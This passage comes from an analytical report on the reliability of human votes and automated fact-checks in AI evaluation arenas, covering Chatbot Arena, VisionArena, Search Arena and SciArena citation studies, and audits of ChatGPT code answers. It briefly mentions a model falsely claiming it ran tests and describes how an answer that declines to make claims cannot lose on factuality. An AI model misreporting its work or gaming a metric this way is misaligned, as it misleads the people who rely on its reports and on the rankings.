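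Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tried to close that gap by managing labelers closely. New labelers labeled a shared set of summaries, and for some comparisons they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept labelers who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, then stayed in touch with them through a chat room and office hours. On pairs of summaries from the same model, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points). Both figures exclude comparisons where someone had no preference.

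With these numbers, the accuracy formula gives 90% for the labelers and 84% for the researchers who had trained them. Sampling error may explain part of this odd result. The team had also selected and coached the labelers to choose as the researchers did, so the two groups probably made some of the same mistakes. Shared mistakes break the independence assumption and raise the labelers' score.

The researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and about 80% of the easiest. Agreement reached about 95% when they discussed the comparisons first. Discussion helps people notice their own mistakes, but it also lets one person persuade the other, so the 95% figure does not measure independent judgement.

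Another result from Stiennon and colleagues can be used to test how much of the disagreement was random. Labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time. Where the team had enough shared comparisons, a single labeler also agreed with a researcher 72% of the time, and the majority choice of three labelers agreed with a researcher 77% of the time. If the labelers' errors were purely random, the formula would put each labeler's accuracy at 83%, a majority of three at 92%, and that majority's agreement with a researcher at 78%. The actual gain, from 72% to 77%, was almost as large as the formula predicts, so most of the disagreement between labelers and researchers behaved like noise. This test would not detect a bias that the labelers shared with the researchers.

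In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic selected crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk mainly by how well they wrote and how varied their conversations were. They largely let the workers decide what "helpful" meant. The team later found that researchers and crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time, which it called poor.

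If Anthropic's researchers were as accurate as the formula implies Stiennon's were, their 63% agreement with the crowdworkers would put the crowdworkers' accuracy at about 69%. The comparison is rough, because judging open-ended conversations is a different task from judging summaries. The crowdworkers were told to reward only helpful and honest answers, but the team did not expect them to check many facts. The crowdworkers often preferred answers with broken web links, which they could have detected by clicking them.

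### Ties and the VisionArena audit

The second audit of Chatbot Arena covers questions about images. *VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) sampled five English-language battles for each pair of models, so the sample included closely matched pairs as well as unequal ones. Four PhD students supplied 516 labels, and three of them labeled the same 100 battles. On those 100, excluding ties, users agreed with experts 72% of the time and experts agreed with each other 77% of the time. With ties included, the rates fell to 56% and 59%.

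The VisionArena experts labeled by preference, whereas Chiang and colleagues had told theirs to check facts. The VisionArena figures therefore indicate how much users' and PhD students' preferences agree, and both groups may prefer a wrong answer. The researchers also ranked the models by the users' votes and by the experts' labels, and the rankings were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.87 (1 would mean the same order).

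Agreement falls so much when ties count partly because a third option gives people another way to differ. Two people may both think the first answer is slightly better, but one votes for it and the other votes "tie". Zheng and colleagues found the same drop among 58 expert-level judges, most of them graduate students, who agreed 81% of the time without ties and 63% with them. They would have agreed 50% and 33% of the time by chance.

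*BrowserArena* (2025), where people compare AI agents doing tasks on the web, is a more extreme case. New annotators agreed with each other on 57.6% of judgements, or 83% without ties. Their majority verdict matched the original vote on 63.2% of tasks, and on every task once the researchers removed ties and forced a choice. The researchers conclude that people differ mostly in how large a difference they require before naming a winner. However, leaving out ties overstates agreement, because the excluded battles are likely to be the difficult ones.

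The next table applies the accuracy formula to the audits that compared judges on two-way choices. When an audit has two rates of agreement with experts, the table uses their average. For the animation study, it gives the range of accuracies consistent with the published rates.

| Audit | Experts with each other | Voters or labelers with experts | Implied accuracy of experts | Implied accuracy of voters or labelers |
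|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues, Llama-2-13B | 89.8% | 75.3% | 95% | 78% |
| Chiang and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 79.4% | 78.5% | 88% | 87% |
| Chou and colleagues, without ties | 77% | 72% | 87% | 80% |
| *BigCodeArena* | 83.2% | 83.2% | 91% | 91% |
| *Can Large Models Fool the Eye?* | 94.9% and 96.2% | 84.3% to 88.7% | 97% to 98% | 86% to 91% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 73% | 77% | 84% | 90% |

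The VisionArena rates imply lower accuracies when ties are included, about 75% for experts and 70% for users. These estimates assume that "tie" counts as a single third option and that errors are split evenly between the two wrong options.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports that the share of "both are bad" votes on unchanged pairs of Chatbot Arena models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024. The stronger model's share of votes that named a winner showed no trend in 2024. Audits from different years are therefore easier to compare if they leave out ties and "both are bad" votes, although their models and questions still differ.

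### Surge AI's 500 votes

Surge AI reports that it analyzed 500 Chatbot Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one of its two examples, the winning answer placed a line from *The Wizard of Oz* at Dorothy's first sight of the Emerald City, while the losing answer correctly placed it at her arrival in Oz. In the other, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The voter could have caught this mistake by calculating the pans' areas, which are about 64 and 117 square inches.

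Both examples are fair criticisms, because anyone can check the point on which the answers differ. Surge's explanation of the votes has less support. It writes that the cake-pan voter chose the false answer because it looked more confident, but gives no evidence of what the voter was thinking. It also says that visitors spend two seconds skimming the answers, but gives no timing data. In *LMArena is a cancer on AI*, an online discussion that jumploops started about Surge's article, one visitor wrote that he asks about niche subjects he knows well so that mistakes are easy to spot. Another replied that he was probably not typical, but neither had data on other voters.

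Surge does not describe how it chose the 500 votes, who judged them, how many people judged each one, whether they knew how the public had voted, or how they handled ties. A commenter in the same discussion pointed out that Surge sells expert review of training data, so it gains if developers stop trusting volunteers. Chiang and colleagues also had an interest in showing that their site worked, but they published enough of their method for others to see its weaknesses.

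How much Surge's 52% disagreement rate conflicts with the other audits depends heavily on how ties were handled. If its reviewers could call a battle a tie and any mismatch counted as a disagreement, the closest comparison is VisionArena, where users and experts disagreed 44% of the time. The margin of error is about 4 points for a random sample of 500 votes and roughly 10 for VisionArena's 100 battles, so in that case the voters in the two audits could be of similar quality. VisionArena's experts also disagreed with each other 41% of the time, so most of Surge's 52% might be ordinary differences of opinion.

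If Surge left out ties, its figure is harder to explain. Voters who chose at random would disagree with any reviewer about half the time. For the true disagreement rate to exceed 50%, either the voters or the reviewers would have to choose the worse answer more often than not. Voters could do so if they strongly preferred long, heavily formatted answers and those answers were usually worse, but two examples are not enough to show that they were.

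Surge's result would also be weaker evidence if only one person judged each vote. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), experts compared research ideas from language models, and their agreement on overall quality was only 56.8%, counting a tie as half a vote for each side. A single expert who re-judged a colleague's choices there would reject many of them, even if neither had made a mistake. Judges can also be unsure of their own choices. When judges in the study by Zheng and colleagues disagreed with GPT-4 and then read its reasoning, they considered it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%.

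How Surge chose the votes could explain the rest. Suppose experts would dispute about 25% of all votes, close to the rate in the Llama battles. Surge's sample would reach 52% if it were a little over three times as likely to pick a disputed vote as an undisputed one. That could easily happen if someone looked for battles with obvious mistakes, or for wins by models known for long answers and emojis.

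## Chatbot Arena answers fact-checked claim by claim

The expert audits of Chatbot Arena covered a few hundred battles each, because a careful person needs several minutes per battle. Arena, the company behind the site, used machines to check the facts in about 170,000 battles, in a project that its *Product Changelog* says launched on 14 July 2026. The machines checked individual claims, so their verdicts are correctness judgements. Arena used these verdicts to pick the more factual answer in each battle, then combined the results with the public's votes in a new ranking.

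Arena already corrected its ranking for the influence of style on votes. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), which rates models in the same way, this correction has been the default since May 2025. In May 2026, Arena added corrections for two more biases, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. In battles that interrupt an ordinary chat with one model, visitors favored the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. None of these corrections can show whether a particular answer is wrong, so Arena had to check the answers to find out.

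### From an answer to a probability

Arena drew a random sample of battles and extracted the atomic claims from each answer, which are short statements containing one piece of information each. Researchers had used this technique for several years. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) recounts that FActScore (2023) split biographies into atomic claims and that VeriScore (2024) extracted only verifiable ones. Arena likewise kept only objective, unambiguous claims that a web search could settle, such as the age of the US president or the default setting of a function in a programming library. It excluded opinions about whether the president is doing a good job and details from invented stories.

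A system of search agents, language models that can look things up on the web, then estimated the probability that each claim was true. Arena calibrated these estimates using a set of claims it had already fact-checked. For example, if the agents gave some claims a 99% probability but only 92% of such claims were true, calibration would lower the 99% to 92%. Finally, Arena averaged the probabilities within each answer and compared the two averages.

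Arena reports these figures for Text Arena, its main chat ranking, and for Search Arena, where the models can search the web:

| | Text Arena | Search Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Battles | about 130,000 | about 40,000 |
| Claims checked | over 1.3 million | over 700,000 |
| Average claims per answer | 5 | nearly 10 |
| Battles with a checkable claim in at least one answer | 76% | 88% |
| Claims judged true | 87% | 89% |

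If errors were independent, half of text answers with five claims and 69% of search answers with ten would contain at least one false claim. The actual shares are probably lower, since errors tend to cluster in bad answers.

Experts could not have checked this many claims. *DeepFact* (2026), a collection of 944 claims with expert verdicts for testing automated fact-checkers, took more than 400 hours of human work, or about 25 minutes per claim. At that rate, 2 million claims would take more than 800,000 hours.

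### From probabilities to a ranking

Arena converts the gap between the two averages into a result between 0 and 1:

result for A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(p_A − p_B)/T))

Here p_A and p_B are the average truth probabilities of the two answers, and T determines how much a gap between them counts. A result of 0.5 is a tie. Arena set T so that the fact-check results vary as much as human votes do, which pushes many of them close to 0 or 1. For example, if a quarter of votes are ties, worth 0.5, and the rest are split evenly between 0 and 1, a typical fact-check must give one answer about 0.93 and the other 0.07 to match that variance. A small gap in average truth can therefore count almost as much as a clear vote.

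Some answers make no checkable claims, and Arena scores their battles by separate rules:

| Answers with checkable claims | Fact-check result |
|---|---|
| Both | The formula above |
| One, and its claims are true on the whole | Tie |
| One, and its claims are false on the whole | The answer with the claims loses |
| Neither | None; only the vote counts |

An answer that makes no claims can tie or win on factuality, but it can't lose. A model that declined every question would therefore do at least as well on factuality as one that tied every time, and better than one whose claims were slightly less accurate than its rivals'. Arena relies on votes to penalize a model that declines every question, because visitors rarely prefer an uninformative answer.

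A single Bradley-Terry fit then finds one score per model by minimizing

(1 − w) × (penalty for votes) + w × (penalty for fact-checks)

plus a small term that discourages extreme scores. The factuality weight w is 25% by default. Users can switch the combined ranking on, but they can't change the weight, according to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026).

The weight would have almost no effect if Arena added up all the battles, because votes far outnumber fact-checks. TechCentral's *AI Barometer* (2026) reported 7.15 million votes in Text Arena in early July. Arena therefore presumably averages each penalty over its own battles. One fact-checked battle would then affect the ranking roughly 20 times as much as one vote, and a checker's mistake would distort it correspondingly more than a visitor's.

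### When the vote and the fact-check disagree

Suppose a visitor asks for help planning a museum trip. Answer A makes ten checkable claims. The checkers give nine of them a 95% probability of being true, but give the tenth, that the museum opens on Mondays, a probability of 5%. Answer B makes three claims, each with a 95% probability of being true. The visitor votes for A because it is more detailed.

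A's average is (9 × 0.95 + 0.05) / 10 = 0.86, and B's is 0.95. If T is set to 0.05 for illustration, A's result is 1 / (1 + e^1.8), or about 0.14. B therefore gets 86% of a win under the fact-check, although the vote counts as a full win for A.

The fact-check result would be the same if A had the right opening days but the wrong birth year for the architect. A visitor could ignore a wrong birth year, but wrong opening days could ruin the trip. A could also improve its result without correcting anything, by adding twenty true but trivial claims. At 95% each, they would raise its average to 0.92 and its result to 0.35.

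Other ways of scoring claims would favor A. *FactCorrector* (2026) describes a measure that combines precision, the share of claims that a source supports, with recall, the number of supported claims divided by a target number and capped at 1. With a target of ten, A scores 0.9 on both precision and recall, for a combined score of 0.9. B has perfect precision but a recall of 0.3, for a combined score of 0.46. Arena's factuality measure has no recall term, so A gets credit for telling the visitor more only through the votes.

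The effect on the ranking depends on many such battles. Suppose two models meet often, voters choose model A 60% of the time, and its average fact-check result is 0.3. If these are the only two models and the extra term is negligible, A's fitted chance of winning is 0.6 × (1 − w) + 0.3 × w. The last column gives the equivalent gap in Arena's rating points, where a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%.

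| Factuality weight | Fitted chance that A wins | A's lead in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 70 |
| 25% | 52.5% | 17 |
| 33% | 50% | 0 |
| 100% | 30% | −147 |

Model A stays ahead at the default weight, although it clearly loses on factuality. Arena's statement that non-factual models will be "essentially unable to top the leaderboard" therefore holds only where the lead in votes is small. Leads are usually small at the top, where TechCentral found the ten best models within about 30 points of each other. A model with a 30-point lead over a rival would lose that lead if its average fact-check result against the rival fell below about 0.37.

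### Preference and factuality across models

Arena found only a weak positive correlation between models' preference scores and their factuality scores. Most of the models voters like best lose points as factuality is given more weight. OpenAI's GPT models and SpaceXAI's Grok models gain or stay level, while Anthropic's Claude models and Google's Gemini models fall or stay level. Meta's muse-spark-1.1 and Baidu's ernie-5.1 fall sharply. OpenAI was the only developer whose flagship models had steadily become more factual, and Google's most factual models were still from the older Gemini 2.5 series.

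The fall of the top models is weaker evidence against voters than it may seem. When two measures are weakly correlated, whatever ranks highest on one will usually be closer to average on the other. With a correlation of 0.2, for example, models two standard deviations above average in votes would be expected to be only 0.4 standard deviations above average in factuality. Their combined scores would fall as factuality received more weight, even if nothing that pleased voters made answers less accurate. The top models were also not a varied group, since Anthropic held the top five places in early July.

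A weak correlation doesn't show that voters ignore errors either. If models differ by only a few percentage points in their share of true claims, voters could care about accuracy and still rank the models mainly by other qualities.

The ranking also can't show how people voted in individual battles. If two models meet in 1,000 battles and each gives the more factual answer in 500, each wins 500 votes whether voters always choose the more factual answer or always choose the less factual one. The models tie on both preference and factuality in either case, so the ranking is the same.

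Arena could tell these cases apart by counting how often the vote and the fact-check favored different answers. It has both for the same battles, but its post doesn't give that count. A useful breakdown would also separate large factual gaps from small ones and compare answers of similar length, since Arena points out that a long answer with many facts can win a vote by seeming comprehensive while also introducing errors. Without that breakdown, the audit is good evidence that a ranking by votes leaves out much of what a ranking by factual accuracy would measure, but it doesn't show how often voters miss factual errors or how large their bias is.

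### How accurate the checkers are

In its post, Arena does not report its checkers' accuracy, how many verified claims it used for calibration, or who verified them. Calibration alone does not establish accuracy, because a checker that gave every claim an 87% chance of being true would be perfectly calibrated on average in Text Arena but unable to tell a true claim from a false one. It would score every battle where both answers made claims as a tie.

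Even fairly accurate checkers would label many true claims false, because most claims are true. Suppose the checkers gave true-or-false verdicts and were right 95% of the time on both true and false claims. If they labeled 87% of claims true, about 91% would actually be true, and around 35% of the claims they labeled false would be true. At 93% accuracy, that last share would be about half. These mistakes would partly cancel out when Arena averages over thousands of battles, unless they affected some models more than others.

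Evidence from other automated checkers is mixed:

- *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports 93% agreement between human annotators and automated judgements of whether a source supported a claim. That task is easier than Arena's, because the checker already has the source.

- Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims. The models did poorly at matching the verdicts of professional fact-checkers, even with web search. They had to choose among six grades of truth, which is much harder than deciding between true and false.

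- Lenz Research, part of a company that runs a fact-checking platform, gave five leading models 1,000 claims that users had submitted. Dr. Web's *LLM-Uneinigkeit* reports that the models were unanimous on only 328 of them. On 34% of the claims, at least two verdicts were two or more steps apart on a four-step scale. People probably submit claims that they already doubt, so routine claims in chatbot answers may cause less disagreement.

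Arena uses several verifiers for each claim, but models trained on similar web pages may all label the same false claim as true. A search tool helps only if the agent uses it and finds a better source. *EAVer* (2026), a different fact-checking agent, searches only when its confidence is low for at least one claim in a group of related claims, so it could pass a false claim without searching if its confidence is high for the whole group.

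A checker might also favor models related to it. In September 2026, Arena reported that language models acting as judges preferred their own answers 70% more often than humans did. Checking one claim against web sources is less open to this bias than choosing between whole answers. But Arena doesn't name the models behind its search agents in its post, so outsiders can't test whether the agents favor any developer.

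The reference can also be out of date. Arena's help page gives "The Eiffel Tower is 330 meters tall" as an example of incorrect information, although a new antenna brought the tower to that height in 2022. The same page calls the checking "very pedantic" and says it may not match what people find useful. It also distinguishes factuality from hallucination. Hallucination includes false statements about the conversation itself, such as a model's claim that it ran tests when it ran none, which a web search can't check.

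No outside group seems to have published a re-check of Arena's claims, and Arena's changelogs list no revision of the factuality method through late October 2026. On 30 July, the company added AutoEval, which estimates a new model's rating before it has enough votes. AutoEval uses reward models based on millions of Arena votes, so it may miss the same false claims that voters miss.

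## Citations that do not support the claim

People who can't check a claim themselves may look for a source. Chatbots that search the web cite sources, but a citation is evidence only if the cited page supports the claim. Two studies tested whether voters reward good citations more than bad ones. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that the public favored answers with more citations, whether or not the citations supported the claims. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers reading answers about scientific literature favored citations that supported the claims and penalized those that didn't.

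In both studies, a language model checked the citations, and the authors tested whether its verdicts predicted the votes. The votes are preference labels, while the verdicts are correctness judgements about whether a source supports a claim. Arena's fact-checking agents could search the whole web for evidence, but these models considered only the cited source, so a claim with an irrelevant citation can still be true.

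### Sorting the citations

Search Arena opened in March 2025 as a tab on the Chatbot Arena site. In seven weeks it collected 12,652 votes on pairs of answers, nearly all from models with web search. Visitors asked for a single fact in only 19% of the questions. Most wanted something broader, such as an analysis, a recommendation or a summary of several sources.

Miroyan and colleagues examined the citations in about 800 conversations, roughly 100 for each of eight kinds of question. They downloaded the cited pages and left out samples whose pages failed to download. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, then split each answer into claims and paired each claim with the page cited for it. The same model read the page and labeled it as supporting the claim, contradicting it or being irrelevant to it.

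Suppose an answer says that a phone's battery lasts 20 hours and cites a review. The claim and citation form a supporting pair if the reviewer measured 20 hours, a contradicting pair if the reviewer measured 12, and an irrelevant pair if the review covers only the camera. A review that says the battery "lasts all day" is harder to classify. The model was told to use the irrelevant label only for pages completely unrelated to the claim, and it had no label for partial support. Among the pairs labeled irrelevant, the researchers found loosely related sources, invented connections and claims that differed subtly from the page. A visitor would often have to open the page and read it closely to notice the problem.

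Human experts checked some of the labels, but the authors don't report how often they agreed with the model.

The researchers counted the supporting, irrelevant and contradicting claim-citation pairs in every answer and added the counts to the Bradley-Terry model that ranks the chatbots. The coefficients were 0.29 for supporting pairs and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Contradicting pairs had no significant effect.

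### From coefficients to votes

Both studies took their method from LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the group that then ran Chatbot Arena. For each feature, LMSYS calculates

(amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B)

and then normalizes the result, presumably by dividing it by its standard deviation across battles. A coefficient therefore gives the effect of a typical relative difference between two answers, not the effect of one more citation or word. If the standard deviation for citations were 0.3, for example, an answer with 13 citations would be one unit ahead of an answer with 7.

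The table shows how often an answer would win if it were one unit ahead on a feature and the two answers were otherwise evenly matched.

| Feature | Search Arena: coefficient | Chance of winning | SciArena: coefficient | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% | 0.039 | 51% |
| Supporting citations | 0.285 | 57% | 0.155 | 54% |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.273 | 57% | −0.154 (includes contradicting) | 46% |
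| Contradicting citations | not significant | – | counted with irrelevant | – |
| Length | 0.334 | 58% | 0.141 | 53.5% |

Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users don't distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations. If so, users favor answers with many citations whether or not those citations support the claims. But the two kinds of citation could have nearly equal coefficients for other reasons.

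With about 800 votes, each coefficient has a margin of error of at least ±0.14, and the difference between two coefficients has a margin of about ±0.2. With a sample this small, the study could fail to detect visitors giving supporting citations twice the weight of irrelevant ones, or moderately penalizing contradicting ones. The scaling makes such a penalty harder to detect, because one contradiction against none and ten against none both count as a difference of 1.

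Length may account for part of both effects. A longer answer makes more claims, so it tends to have more pairs of every type, and the authors mention no control for length in this analysis. Suppose that visitors ignored citations and cared only about length, with the coefficient of 0.334 from the table, and that each pair count had a correlation of 0.6 with length and 0.3 with the other count. An analysis that left out length would then give both supporting and irrelevant pairs a coefficient of about 0.15.

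Labeling errors would also shrink any real difference between the coefficients. If 70% of the pairs were supporting and the rest were irrelevant, and Gemini labeled 85% of each type correctly, about 29% of the pairs it called irrelevant would actually be supporting. Errors at that rate wouldn't make the coefficients equal on their own.

The preference for more citations is a more secure finding because it is based on all the votes. It was strongest for requests for analysis and not significant for requests for practical guidance, such as help with debugging.

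Visitors also favored some kinds of source over others. The coefficient was 0.073 for citing technology sites such as Stack Overflow, about 0.06 for citing community sites and for citing social media, and −0.071 for citing Wikipedia. These effects are small, and the one for Wikipedia may not be a bias. In the paper's example, a visitor who asked about sports news rejected an answer that cited Wikipedia in favor of one that cited a news outlet with more recent information.

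### Researchers' votes on SciArena

SciArena is a similar site for questions about scientific papers, run by researchers at Yale, New York University and the Allen Institute for AI. Its first voters were 102 researchers, mostly doctoral students, who had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and received an hour of training. Voting later opened to other people, and the site had 20,832 votes by January 2026.

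When someone asks a question, a search system finds relevant passages from papers and gives the best 30 to both models. Each model writes an answer from this shared list and cites the papers it uses. Both models are told to write in plain text, and another model removes any remaining formatting. By contrast, Search Arena's models did their own searches, and some searched much more widely than others.

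Zhao and colleagues randomly selected 3,000 votes and used o4-mini, an OpenAI model, to compare the content of each cited paper with what the answer said about it. They combined irrelevant and contradicting citations into one category. A supporting citation helped an answer about as much as one in this category hurt it. The number of citations had little effect.

Length also mattered less on SciArena than on other sites. Zhao and colleagues compare their coefficient of 0.141 with 0.25 on Chatbot Arena, 0.27 on VisionArena and 0.33 on Search Arena. At these coefficients, the longer answer would win 53.5% of the time on SciArena and 56% to 58% of the time on the other three sites. The Chatbot Arena figure comes from an analysis that also controlled for formatting. Without that control, LMSYS got 0.267.

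The votes on SciArena seem fairly reliable. When second experts from closely related fields re-judged 400 comparisons, they agreed with the first experts 82% of the time. Researchers who judged their own comparisons again at least two weeks later made the same choice 94% of the time. Three SciArena authors also reviewed 133 votes from the wider research community and considered 74% clearly reasonable, 17% debatable and 9% wrong. They apparently knew how each person had voted when they reviewed the votes.

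On Search Arena, three experts agreed with the visitors' votes 68% of the time on a sample of 100, excluding ties. The paper doesn't report how often the experts agreed with each other. If they agreed 77% of the time, as the experts in the VisionArena audit did, the formula from that audit would put the visitors' accuracy at about 74%.

### Whether expertise explains the difference

Researchers may well notice a bad citation that a member of the public would miss. They are used to reading claims and references together, and they may already know the cited paper, or at least what its authors work on.

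The two coefficients for irrelevant citations differ by 0.43, with a margin of error of about 0.16, so chance can't explain the difference. Careless voting can't explain SciArena voters' weaker preference for length either. Random votes push every coefficient toward zero, but SciArena's votes appear to be less random than Search Arena's.

But the sites differ in many ways besides their voters. On Search Arena, a model that finds more useful pages may write a better answer and also cite more sources. Voters who cared only about content would then tend to choose answers with more citations. On SciArena, both models start with the same 30 passages, so extra citations are a much weaker sign of the quality of the research behind an answer. The same voters could plausibly produce a coefficient of 0.209 on one site and 0.039 on the other.

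The shared instructions and plain format may also affect the length comparison. If they made SciArena's answers more similar in length, one unit on SciArena would represent a smaller difference in length than one unit on Search Arena. If relative differences in length varied half as much on SciArena as on Search Arena, voters with the same preference for length would have a coefficient of 0.167 on SciArena, close to the observed 0.141.

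On Search Arena, the length coefficient for questions about a single fact was 0.156, less than half the overall figure and nearly as low as SciArena's. A length coefficient can therefore halve with the kind of question, without any change in the voters' expertise. Chou and colleagues similarly found that style strongly influenced votes in open-ended image tasks such as captioning and humor. The Search Arena finding doesn't directly explain SciArena's result, because most SciArena questions ask for explanations, research trends or open challenges.

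SciArena's combined category of irrelevant and contradictory citations also makes it hard to compare the public with the researchers. The two groups might treat irrelevant citations alike if most of the category consisted of contradictions and researchers penalized those heavily. SciArena doesn't report how many citations of each type the category contained. The checkers also worked differently. Gemini judged one claim against a web page, while o4-mini judged everything an answer said about a paper against that paper's content.

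It is also unclear how closely the researchers read the sources. In one published comparison, two answers cite the same study of how the average number of meanings per word children use grows with age. The growth slows at about 31 months according to Claude Opus 4's answer, and near 32 months according to o3's. Both figures may be rounded from the same number, but Zhao and colleagues, who praise o3's answer for its detail, don't mention the difference. A reader could prefer an answer for its detailed account of a paper without checking whether the details were right.

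Not every SciArena voter was a verified expert. The first 102 researchers had a publication record, but later voters only had to accept the terms of use and pass an automated check for unusual voting. SciArena doesn't compare the citation preferences of the two groups, which would have been a useful test of expertise on the same site.

Expertise plausibly explains at least part of the difference in how voters treated irrelevant citations. It is a less secure explanation for the difference in length coefficients. Separating expertise from the other causes would require researchers and members of the public to judge the same answers in the same format.

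### Experiments with citations

The results from both sites are correlational, as Miroyan and colleagues acknowledge for Search Arena.

Arena randomly showed citations in either the model provider's own style or a standard one. Its launch post reported a coefficient of 0.044 in favor of the standard style, equivalent to a 51% win rate. In the later paper, Miroyan and colleagues found no significant effect. Citation style therefore seems to matter very little, but this doesn't show what would happen if a citation pointed to the wrong page.

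In another experiment, the team compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search on the ordinary chat site, and turned off citations to avoid influencing voters. The version with search won 143 battles and lost 156, with 245 ties. On Search Arena, where citations were visible, models with search beat Gemini 2.5 Pro without search 126 to 90, with 99 ties. The visible citations may have helped, but the questions and opposing models also differed.

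Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, assigned citations at random. They recruited 303 people through Prolific, who each asked ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences if necessary. Participants saw no citations, one or five, displayed as numbers that showed a web address when they moved the mouse over them. In one version, the addresses were the top Google results for the answer. In another, they came from other participants' questions and were unrelated to the answer.

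People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. Ding and colleagues report that even random citations increased trust, though less than valid ones. Participants looked at a citation's address for 9.8% of the answers that had citations. When they looked at one for an answer with random citations, their average rating was 7.55, which wasn't significantly different from the 7.73 for answers with no citations. They may have looked because they already doubted the answer, so this comparison doesn't show that seeing the wrong address reduced their trust.

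The experiment supports the idea that people respond to the mere presence of a citation, but the statistical evidence is weaker than it appears. The test comparing zero, one and five citations treats about 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten of them. It gives an F statistic (the variation between groups relative to the variation within them) of 10.23. If two ratings from the same person had a correlation of 0.3, the F statistic would fall to about 2.8, just below the usual significance threshold of about 3.0.

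Ding and colleagues searched for the "valid" citations after ChatGPT had written the answer, so the pages they found were relevant but may not have supported every claim. The experiment therefore compared relevant pages with unrelated ones, which are easier to tell apart than a page that supports a claim and a page that only discusses the same subject. It also measured trust in single answers, and citations may make a person trust an answer more without making them choose it over another.

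## Code judged by reading and then by running it

Deciding whether a web page supports a claim requires reading both and forming an opinion. But an auditor can often check a program by running it, so audits of code can show fairly precisely what readers miss.

### ChatGPT's answers to Stack Overflow questions

On Stack Overflow, programmers answer each other's questions, and the asker can mark one answer as accepted. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) put 517 of these questions to the free version of ChatGPT, which then used GPT-3.5. They presented the final paper in 2024 at CHI, a human-computer interaction conference, and its figures differ from the preprint's.

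Two of the researchers compared ChatGPT's answers with the accepted human answers, sentence by sentence, and consulted documentation, tutorials and blog posts. They practised on small batches until their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, rose from 0.45 to 0.83, then divided the remaining answers between them. The work took 216 hours, or about 25 minutes per answer. Kabir and colleagues don't describe a systematic test run of the code, so their reference judgement is an expert review, done by one person for most answers.

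Of the answers audited, 52% contained incorrect information. A single error, even a misused term, made an answer incorrect, so that figure is not the share of programs that failed. Of the incorrect answers, 54% misunderstood the question, 36% contained a false statement, 28% contained faulty code and 12% misused a term, with some answers having more than one of these errors. Only about 15% of all answers contained faulty code, so an audit that relied on running code would have missed most of the incorrect answers.

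Few of the code errors would have been obvious to someone who ran the program once. Syntax mistakes, which a computer reports immediately, made up 2% of the errors. Wrong logic, which often lets a program run without an error message but give the wrong result, accounted for 48%, and wrong use of a library or function for 39%.

The 52% also depends on the choice of questions. Kabir and colleagues sampled roughly equal numbers of popular, average and rarely viewed questions, and ChatGPT's error rate was 45% on popular questions and 58% on rarely viewed ones. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so the figure is weak evidence of how often current models make mistakes.

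### Twelve programmers and 56 pairs of answers

Kabir and colleagues then tested whether programmers notice such errors. They recruited 11 students and one software engineer by word of mouth. For each question, a participant read ChatGPT's answer and the accepted human answer in random order, rated both for correctness and quality, and chose one. Participants could search the web and run the code, but they could not look at Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. Each had 20 minutes for up to eight questions. Together they rated 56 pairs of answers, taking a little over four minutes per pair.

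Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer 34.8% of the time and failed to recognise incorrect answers 39.3% of the time. Of the ChatGPT answers they preferred, 77.3% were incorrect.

ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions incorrectly, so someone who chose without regard for correctness would have picked a wrong answer in about 62.5% of the cases where they chose ChatGPT. With only about 20 such choices, chance could produce the observed 77.3%, so the figure is weak evidence that participants preferred wrong answers. Participants also got through fewer than five questions each on average. If they met the questions with wrong answers more often than the others, the expected share of wrong choices would be higher than 62.5%.

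The miss rate is uncertain too. If five-eighths of the 56 pairs contained a wrong ChatGPT answer, participants judged a wrong answer about 35 times, which gives a margin of error of roughly 16 percentage points either way. The true margin is wider, because the judgements came from only 12 people and concerned only five wrong answers. Kabir and colleagues don't report the counts behind the percentages or how often participants mistook a correct answer for a wrong one.

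On average, the participants rightly rated the human answers as more correct, giving them 4.41 out of 5 and ChatGPT's 3.21. However, they recognised which answer came from ChatGPT about 81% of the time, so some may have marked it down because they distrusted ChatGPT.

In interviews, seven of the 12 participants said they missed errors because ChatGPT's explanations were logical and its solutions thorough and readable. Kabir and colleagues also compared the wording of 2,000 ChatGPT answers with that of the human answers. ChatGPT used about 10% fewer tentative words, such as "perhaps", but did not use more words of certainty. This fits the preference data of Zhou and colleagues, in which raters marked down hedges but did not reward emphatic certainty. The evidence that style caused the misses comes only from what participants said afterwards, since nobody varied the style while keeping the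 errors fixed.

Six participants blamed their lack of expertise. The researchers found no significant relation between how well participants said they knew a topic and whether they overlooked errors, but the study had too few judgements to detect anything but a very strong relation.

### Correct, fast and secure programs

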